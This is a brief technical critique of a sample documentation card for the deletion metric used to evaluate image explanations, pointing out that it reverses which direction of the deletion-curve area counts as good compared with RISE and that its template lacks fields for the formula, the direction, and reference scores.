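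The sample card for the deletion metric usefully warns about unnatural images and correlated features. But it treats a high area under the deletion curve as good, whereas in *RISE*, the paper it cites for the metric, a low area is good. The template has no field for the formula or for which direction is better, so a reader could not find this error from the card alone. It also has no field for the scores of a known correct explanation and a random one, the two numbers a reader would need most to decide whether the metric is at fault for a bad result.
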